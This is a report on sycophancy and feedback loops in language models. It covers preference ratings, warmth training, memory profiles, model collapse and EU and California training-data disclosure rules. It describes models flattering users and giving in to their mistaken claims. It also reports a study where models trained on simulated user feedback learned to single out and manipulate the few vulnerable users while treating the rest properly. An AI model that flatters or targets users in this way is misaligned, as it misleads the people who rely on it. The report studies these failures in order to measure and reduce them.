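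The studies most likely disagree because the user says different things in each. The objection from Yao and colleagues gives no reason and no other answer. To test whether models give in, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals at four levels, from a simple objection to appeals to authority, explanations and citations. After a passage that argues for answer C and cites a source, a base model is likely to continue with C. When Yao and colleagues had the user reply "I think the answer is X", the Llama base model switched to X about half the time, much closer to the 59% that Yang and colleagues found.

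How the researchers read the answers could also contribute. Yang and colleagues had the models write freely, filtered out incoherent answers, which base models produce more often, and used another model to judge the rest. Yao and colleagues counted only cases where the model still gave a letter, which excluded one base model, OLMo 2, entirely. They also put base models in the same chat format as the finished assistants, but this seems an unlikely explanation, because changing the format neither created nor removed the behaviour. Testing one base model with both kinds of objection, using the same questions and the same way of reading the answers, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

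In both studies, Tülu gave in more after fine-tuning than after preference training, while OLMo models gave in more with each stage after fine-tuning. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy under one recipe and increase it under another, so a developer can't assume either effect without testing.

In most of the finished models, confidence in an answer also had little to do with whether the model abandoned it in conversation. When the user named another answer in a second message, OLMo 2 switched to it on every question it had been most certain about. Qwen 2.5 was the exception and switched on only about a quarter of such questions, so a model can give in when unsure and still hold firm when sure. These were small models that answered with a single letter, and the result may not carry over to models that reason at length first.

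### When agreement is right

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. A test that counts all agreement as a fault would penalize a model for confirming that a landlord must return a deposit on time. A developer who trained a model to do well on that test might get one that quibbles with correct claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore judge the user's claim separately from the model's answer.

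The study's grader, a language model, first labels each claim the user makes, for example as valid, refuted, contested, based on religion or values, or impossible to check from outside. It then rates the model's answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. The grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples and did about as well on 99 harder ones it had not seen. That is good for a judgement of this kind, though the three researchers who rated the 299 examples were also study authors.

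Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this grader to re-examine whether human ratings reward agreement, using three datasets. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic collection, crowd workers wrote requests and picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the third dataset, Community Alignment, in five countries.

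| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak and note that they are often largest where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim is true. This weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery. But a reward model learns nothing about agreeableness from ties, and when ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. A 59% majority is large enough for a reward model to learn, and the fine-tuned models that Liu and colleagues studied exaggerated majorities of about that size.

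The results for mistaken users are less reassuring than the averages. When the grader judged a user's moral or interpersonal claim invalid, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. The Chatbot Arena gap was also larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points) than in low-stakes ones (7.8). Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a commercial chatbot, because its voters had asked the questions themselves. People may be worse than strangers at judging a frank answer about their own quarrels.

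This is still a correlation. The more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more complete, and the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three datasets. A developer could train one copy of a model on the Chatbot Arena votes as they stand and another after rebalancing the votes on mistaken claims, then grade both.

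Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment on written marking schemes. Developers now often have a model score answers for qualities such as empathy, using a scheme that has to describe what empathy looks like. The researchers started from Huang and colleagues' catalogue of Claude's values and chose 20 because they were likely to favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote a marking scheme for each value, and its instructions did not mention sycophancy. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The scheme for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

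For each of 20 values, one copy of a small Llama model was trained with a scheme that emphasised the value and another with a scheme that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test questions and the second on 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral scheme did so on 37.89%, so emphasising a value raised the rate by about two points. The first group had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The overall gap was still widening, up from 1.7 points halfway through training.

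Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked the values to produce this effect, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary training. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were in the opposite direction. But the result shows that a developer can increase sycophancy without collecting any user ratings, by describing a good quality carelessly.

### Warmth, memory and vulnerable users

Training on a friendly style can have the same effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

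The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the difference grew to 11 points. General ability barely changed, so the models hadn't simply become worse. Training two of them on the same conversations in a cold style changed error rates by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, which is strong evidence that warmth itself was responsible rather than fine-tuning in general. (The abstract speaks of rises of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in the results.)

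This experiment used no ratings. It supports Yang and colleagues' finding that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to make a model sycophantic, and it fits the cheerful tone of their highest-scoring datasets. It also suggests another way ratings could do harm. If users upvote friendly answers, a developer who rewards friendliness may get a model that agrees with false beliefs more often, even if no user upvoted a false answer.

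The warm models were 6.8 points behind the original models on plain questions and 11.9 points behind when the message also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. A developer that tested only plain questions would miss much of the problem, including its effect on the users least able to cope with bad advice.

Information about a user can also make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, each from an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, and shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

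Chatbots with memory build such profiles from stored conversations, so a user's past chats can influence the answers even if the company doesn't train on them. Ratings of those answers then partly reflect the profile. The invented profiles were probably tidier than a real chatbot's memory, so the effect could be smaller in practice.

The models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with people who seemed closed to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34% of these people's messages, compared with 14% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

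Ratings can make this kind of difference much worse. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This was easier with simulated users than it would be with real ones, so the experiment shows what the incentive can produce, but not how often it does. An average can also hide the problem. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users and behaves well with the rest, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two bad ones, and the users might have rated those two positively.

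The later studies did not train models on user feedback, so they can't confirm that result. But they found that ordinary models already vary their answers with a user's mood, openness and history. Training on ratings would therefore only have to change how a model treats vulnerable users, since it can already detect them.

### What ratings leave out

People rate an answer when they read it, so ratings miss harm that appears only later. If a chatbot encourages someone to leave a secure job for a weak business idea, that person may click thumbs-up that evening, and the rating stays positive even if the business fails a year later. OpenAI admitted to a version of this problem in its first statement on GPT-4o, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

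Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure, partly because of privacy protections. Anthropic, for example, separates a rating from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with their other conversations. If the same person returns a year later to ask about their debts, nothing connects that conversation to the advice they had approved. A developer could instead ask volunteers to rate the same answers again after six months and see which ratings changed.

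Users can mark an answer down only for faults they notice, so ratings are a poor way to find blind spots that a model and its users share. Even a delayed rating can't correct an omission the user never discovers. For example, a tenant who takes a model's advice to buy a dehumidifier and sees the mould recede may be satisfied for years without learning that the landlord should have paid.

Many users also never rate anything, and those who do may have different tastes. If 10% of users enjoy flattery and rate answers five times as often as the others, they supply 36% of the ratings. Raising everyone's rating rate by the same factor would give the developer more data with the same imbalance. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would help if most of them answered. The developer could also study conversations without ratings, but someone who stops replying may be satisfied, bored or offended.

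When a user asks whether they treated a flatmate unfairly, the user can rate the answer but the flatmate can't. ELEPHANT, the advice test that Yang and colleagues used, comes with a set of cases that can partly make up for this. The set has 1,591 pairs of accounts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and each pair tells the same dispute from both sides. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both people that they did nothing wrong, an answer that might well earn a thumbs-up from each.

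## When models train on users they have influenced

A feedback loop exists when a model changes what its users say or prefer, and that change alters the next model. For example, people who use a chatbot every day may start to write and think more like it, and their conversations then help to train its successor. Ratings can teach a model bad habits even without this loop, when the people who give them never change.

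In a feedback loop, each model leaves its users wanting a little more flattery than before, so the excess of flattery grows with each round of training. Biased ratings alone don't cause this growth. If users' tastes stay the same, training on fresh ratings should produce about the same excess each time. Many people already enjoyed flattery before OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their ratings, so that update could go wrong without a loop.

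### A toy model of the loop

Suppose a 100-point scale measures how strongly someone favours keeping a secure job over starting a business. Users and the chatbot's advice both start at an average of 50. In each round, users' views move a fraction a of the way towards the chatbot's advice. The developer then trains a new version, whose advice moves a fraction w of the way towards the users' new average. Training on user ratings shifts it another b points towards caution, perhaps because people like reassuring answers.

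If the model starts a round g points ahead of its users, the users' move cuts the gap to (1 − a)g, the model's move cuts it to (1 − w)(1 − a)g, and the ratings add b. The gap stops changing when these effects cancel out, which happens at

g = b / (a + w(1 − a))

From then on, users and the model both move by *a* times the gap each round. With *a* = 0.1, *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 point, the gap settles at about 1.8 points and both sides drift by about 0.18 points per round. The table uses *w* = 0.5 throughout.

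| Setting (invented numbers) | Users after 10 rounds | Model after 10 rounds | Users after 50 rounds | Model after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow the model, ratings push it (a = 0.1, b = 1) | 51.5 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Users ignore the model (a = 0, b = 1) | 50.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Ratings don't push, but the model starts at 55 (a = 0.1, b = 0) | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 |

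If users ignore the model, it stays two points too cautious forever, but there is no feedback loop. If the ratings don't push the model and it starts out too cautious, it moves its users by just under a point, and then neither changes further. Drift continues only if both a and b are above zero.

If the developer stopped learning from users' current views (w = 0) but kept using their ratings, the gap would grow to 10 points and the drift to a full point per round. In this model, training on users' views slows the chatbot's drift, while training on their ratings speeds it up.

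The fine-tuned models that Liu and colleagues studied exaggerated the majority opinion, and that tendency could create a similar push even without ratings.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

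Let D(θ) be the data people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. The developer trains the next model to have the lowest average error on D(θ), deploys it, collects new data and repeats. A model with parameters θ is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) gives the same model.

In a made-up example, an event happens 70% of the time when the forecast is a neutral 50%, and each point the forecast rises above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the true rate. A forecast of 70% therefore raises the rate to 74%. A model retrained on that result forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. The final forecast matches the true rate, but the forecast itself caused five of those points. A chatbot that matches its users' opinions exactly could likewise have created some of them.

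Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles when the data respond only mildly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The toy model doesn't settle, because the ratings add a new push in every round. Its users also carry their changed opinions into later rounds, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assumed that the same model always produces the same data.

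*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for strong feedback. Suppose clicks on a video depend 90% on where the platform ranks it and only 10% on its quality. Hardt proves that repeated training can still end up ranking videos by quality if the training limits the size of the predictions. The small part of the signal that doesn't depend on the model eventually determines the order.

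This is reassuring for medical advice, since whether patients recover doesn't depend on how the chatbot rates the treatment. It is less reassuring for a question like security versus adventure, where people's changing tastes may be most of the signal. If experience also pulls users in the toy model a tenth of the way back towards 50 in every round, the drift stops with users at 52 and the model at 54. If the pull is only a hundredth, users end up at 70.

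### Evidence that models change their users

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which changed the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech found the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made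 arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can change opinions, but the researchers biased the assistants on purpose and measured attitudes soon after the writing task. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used ordinary models instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

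Their other experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's comments on each, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made large changes that mostly went in the same direction, even when told to correct only grammar. In one essay, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to correct only the grammar, a model reversed this reason and wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

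An edit like this can feed back into training without changing anyone's mind. If the student submits the corrected essay and a crawler collects it, the next model trains on an argument the student never made.

Few experiments follow influence from people to a model and back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did so in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, where 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. An image-recognition network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants gave that answer 50% of the time at first, averaged 56% while they could see the network's answers, and reached 61% by the end. When people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow.

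The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every group of faces sad. People's answers to questions about values are also inconsistent, so a model might exaggerate a small majority there too. But judging faces is very different from asking for advice. The researchers also didn't train another network on the answers from the second group of people, so they tested only one round of the feedback loop.

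### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such loops could fix a whole population on a false belief through double counting. A user tells a chatbot what they think, the developer trains the next version on many such conversations, and the user then takes the new version's agreement as independent confirmation. They become more confident, and the following version learns from that confidence.

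In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps collecting unbiased but imperfect evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and on a false value if it is greater. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make the group converge on a false value.

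That threshold, which is very low for a chatbot with a billion users, assumes that the AI keeps the same trust in each person as the group grows. If the AI averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂, so the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

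They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each given an opinion based on a Reddit debate. Another copy summarised all their opinions and presented the summary as an expert's view. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. This shows that the process can happen in principle, but it is weak evidence about people. Every participant was the same model, the instructions specified how much to trust the expert, and no new evidence was introduced that could correct a mistake.

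The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations from 167,062 people who used OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

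They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, as it might if that version had learned from users and repeated their ideas back to them. On their main measure, it did at all three switches. In a further test, they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six measures of variety fell after new versions in this test, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure wasn't one of them.

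Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so people may have changed what they used it for. People can also ask about fewer political topics without changing their minds on any of them, so less varied requests don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs. OpenAI could run a much better test by training two versions, one with recent conversations and one without, and randomly assigning users to them.

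### Model collapse and rare viewpoints

Models can also influence their successors through the text they leave on the web. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied model collapse, the gradual loss of information when each generation of a model trains on text from the one before. Early collapse removes rare content, and by late collapse the output has little in common with the original data.

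Rare content is lost first because a sample can miss it by chance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a die. If ten rolls happen to include no 2, a new die based on those rolls can never land on 2. Suppose 1% of a model's articles about damp mention the landlord's duties, and the next model trains on only 100 of those articles. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the duties is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn about the duties from its training data, and neither can any model trained on its output.

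The expected share of articles that mention landlords' duties stays at 1% in each generation, so no single generation is biased against them, but a share that reaches zero can't recover. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process continues indefinitely with no other source of text, only one kind of content survives, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its original share. A consideration found in 1% of articles therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing. Developers train on far more than 100 articles, which slows the process, but they also often have models favour likely words when writing, which speeds it up.

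In the paper's language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, and repeated this for nine generations. By the end, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The earlier loss of rare content is harder to notice than such obvious nonsense and more relevant to blind spots, particularly because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, rare events often concern marginalised groups.

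### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

The most common reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the existing collection. Replacing the stories with a larger number of machine-written ones still made the models worse, so the original stories mattered as well as the amount of text.

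This is good evidence that collapse is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence about blind spots, because average error can stay low while rare features disappear. In a similar experiment with images of faces, keeping the original photographs preserved broad differences such as gender, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses. The children's stories were also a limited test of human variety, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original collection.

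Later work narrows the disagreement. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of collapse, some contradictory, and argues that researchers have neglected more likely harms. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing collection of data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), even a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the source of that data is stable. A developer who generates text once from a fixed model therefore faces a different risk of collapse from one who generates it again with every version.

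Old data can prevent a model from getting worse, but it can't correct an error that was there from the start. Fresh human text could help, according to Hardt's analysis of language models. If each new training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the error shrinks by a tenth each generation, leaving 35% of the original error after ten. If the developer also keeps all the data from earlier generations, the error shrinks much more slowly, and eventually the number of generations has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it leaves out the chance losses that cause collapse.

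They also assume that models haven't influenced the people who write the fresh text. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its experiments, simulated users choose among a model's images, the next version trains on their choices, and their preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. When the users started out preferring aeroplanes and the model trained only on chosen images, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate the output instead when the users started out preferring cats.

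With 90% original photographs in each round, all ten categories stayed close to equal, whichever one the users first preferred. With 50%, four categories that should each have made up 10% of the output fell to between 6% and 8%. Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough original data, the outcome is the same whatever the starting point. At this experiment's settings, however, the proof applies only if machine-made images make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment is therefore more informative here than the proof, although it uses equations in place of real users.

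### Signs to watch for across versions

An outsider could ask each new version of a model the same questions about values and save the answers before the company retires that version. A single jump in the answers suggests a change in the training recipe. A series of small shifts in the same direction, followed by similar shifts in the views of heavy users but not of non-users, would look more like a feedback loop. The comparison with non-users matters because a change in public opinion could shift both the model's answers and its users' views.

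Small drifts are hard to detect, however. In the toy model, users move only 1.5 points in ten rounds, while a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, using the ratio of the second change to the first. If a score rises by 4 points and then by 2, the ratio is 0.5. This works only if nothing else changes between versions, but commercial developers change a great deal.

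Rare content may give an earlier warning, since *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that performance on rare subjects deteriorates early. A tester could have housing lawyers list 50 uncommon but important points, such as a tenant's rights when a landlord dies, and count how many each version of the model mentions without being asked about them. If the rare points disappear while the common ones remain, the model is losing variety, though a developer's preference for shorter answers could have the same effect.

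### What would break the loop

Developers could reduce the push from ratings, bringing b closer to zero, by checking whether the answers people liked were also right. Reducing users' tendency to follow the model is harder, as the failed warnings in the writing experiments suggest. Developers could also avoid double counting by giving less weight to opinions that users expressed only after the chatbot had suggested them.

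Original data limits the drift but doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose the toy model also moves a tenth of the way back towards its original score of 50 in each round, because its training data still includes old text. The drift stops once users and the model have both reached 60. The gap between them is then zero, so a survey would show that the model represents its users perfectly. Researchers would need a record of what people thought earlier to detect the 10-point change.

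Developers can choose original data that preserves what the loop would otherwise remove. When Wei and colleagues included extra photographs of the four shrinking categories, each stayed above 8% of the output even though two-thirds of the training images were machine-made. A developer could include more articles that mention landlords' duties, but would first have to know that such mentions were at risk of disappearing.

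Developers can also filter out machine-written text. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that measures like data cleaning and watermarking can prevent collapse in some settings but fail in others. A filter that catches whole articles written by a chatbot would also miss an opinion that someone picked up from a chatbot and wrote in their own words. A developer could get text and ratings from outside the loop by paying people who rarely use chatbots, but these people may differ from users in other ways, such as age, and their number is probably shrinking.

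## What developers must disclose about training data

The two main disclosure laws, in the European Union and California, now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Many companies also describe it voluntarily in the model or system cards that accompany new models. But neither law requires developers to disclose how much of the data comes from a model's own users, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish that figure. That share partly determines how far a model learns from people it has already influenced.

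### What the two laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" on their websites that addresses twelve topics. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy lists the topics in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

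| Subject | EU form | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Named sources | Large public datasets, crawlers and the biggest crawled websites | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
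| User data | Yes or no, and which products it came from | Whether datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and which models wrote it | Whether the developer used it |
| Filtering | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Weight of each source | Not required | Not among the twelve topics |

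The Commission states in its notice that developers need not disclose the "exact mix" of their sources. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the EU's AI Office for settling on broad ranges. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the text datasets of two models in the middle range could differ in size by a factor of 10,000. The form covers every stage from pretraining to preference training, but a developer gives one set of answers for all of them.

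A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of its kind. If all five of GPT-3's sources, which together held 499 billion tokens, had been public datasets, the threshold would have been about 15 billion tokens. OpenAI would have had to name Common Crawl, Books2 and WebText2, but not Books1 (12 billion tokens) or Wikipedia (3 billion), even though those two made up 11% of the text used in training. The rule counts a dataset's size, so training on Wikipedia more than three times would not have put it over the threshold.

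The form requires developers to disclose even less about licensed data. The Commission's reason is that the rightsholders are parties to the licences, but that doesn't help readers who want to know, for example, which newspapers influenced a model's answers. Developers must list private datasets from other suppliers only if the public already knows about them.

California's AB 2013 covers filtering more broadly than the EU form, which excludes "data selection practices" such as filters meant to make a model more capable. AB 2013 requires developers to give the purpose of any cleaning or processing, though a phrase like "to improve quality" might be enough. More detail would help, because that phrase could describe WebText2's quality filter without disclosing that it was a minimum score on Reddit.

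### Dates, exemptions and penalties

The EU rule took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the training data by the time they release a new model in the EU, but have until 2 August 2027 for models released before the rule took effect. Summaries for those older models may have gaps if the developer explains why it can't reasonably supply the missing information. The rule also covers open-source models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

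California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones (California Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency*, 2024). Developers must also publish a summary before releasing a substantial update, such as a fine-tuned version that works differently, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) on the commentary site Popular AI. The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies.

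The California law sets no penalty. A legislative analysis that Popular AI cites suggests that the state could enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Popular AI mentions no enforcement action in the law's first eleven months.

### What the published summaries reveal

Version 1 of OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began and three months after the model's release. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on over 10 trillion tokens of text, plus images, audio and video, and collected some of the data as late as February 2026. On licensed data, private data and user conversations, the answers are almost the same as those in the GPT-6 Astra summary, so readers can't use the two summaries to explain any difference between the models' values.

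The section on synthetic data is more useful. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 helped generate data for GPT-5.5, and its later summary for Astra lists both models as sources of synthetic data, so a reader can trace influence across the three models. If all three shared an unusual omission, a tester would have reason to check whether synthetic data had passed it on, though shared web text could also explain it. But the tester couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 had written a few thousand safety examples or most of the midtraining data.

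OpenAI's list of public datasets looks incomplete. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.5 on public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but the only one it names is Common Crawl, for text. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same goes for video and audio. That is possible, but it seems more likely that OpenAI read the rule loosely.

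The missing list of websites is a more serious gap for anyone studying values. The form requires a developer to list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. OpenAI instead describes types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". With the domain names, researchers could count the state-controlled news outlets on the list, as Li and colleagues did for the open web. Other developers omit the names too. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that none of the 39 summaries it had located by early August named the specific websites crawled.

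Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains less information about synthetic data than OpenAI's summary. According to the AI Accountability Lab's evaluation, *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic does not list the models that generated synthetic data or the services from which it collected user data. It can matter which model generates the data, so Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Opus 4 write their training examples.

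Anthropic gives some of the missing detail in its *Model Training Notice*. The company says it uses conversations that users submit as feedback, that it flags for breaking its usage policy, or that users have allowed it to train on. It also says that third-party datasets may include physical texts and non-public data from businesses. Flagged conversations could teach a model very different lessons from ones that users liked, but the notice doesn't include the amount of either.

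Some answers give readers almost no information. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that when asked whether it used public data, Microsoft wrote in its data summary for Phi-4 that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources in its summary, and a blank answer doesn't mean "no".

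The disclosures California requires are no more specific. Popular AI reports that OpenAI published a single disclosure for all its systems, listing public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't use it to compare two of OpenAI's models. xAI, the developer of Grok, also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

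### Grades and enforcement

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a system for grading training data summaries with 242 checks, such as whether a developer names its crawlers, and gave more weight to the important ones. They grade transparency (how clear and complete the information is) separately from usefulness (whether people can act on it). In January 2026 they found only five summaries to grade, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

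| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The first two rows are from the original five, and the 2 December list shows a slightly higher usefulness grade for Bria 3.2. A good grade shows that a developer filled in the form well, but it doesn't guarantee that readers can tell what the model learned from. Bria trained its image generator only on licensed data. The form requires very little about such data, and the graders skip questions that don't apply. A text model trained entirely on secret licensed archives could get a good grade for the same reason. The grades also reflect judgement, since one researcher scores each summary and a second checks the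 scores instead of grading it independently.

The AI Office has begun enforcing the wider rules cautiously. In March 2026, one of its officials said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through the summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If those fail, the office can demand documents, test a model directly or order changes. It could therefore learn far more about a data mixture than the public can.

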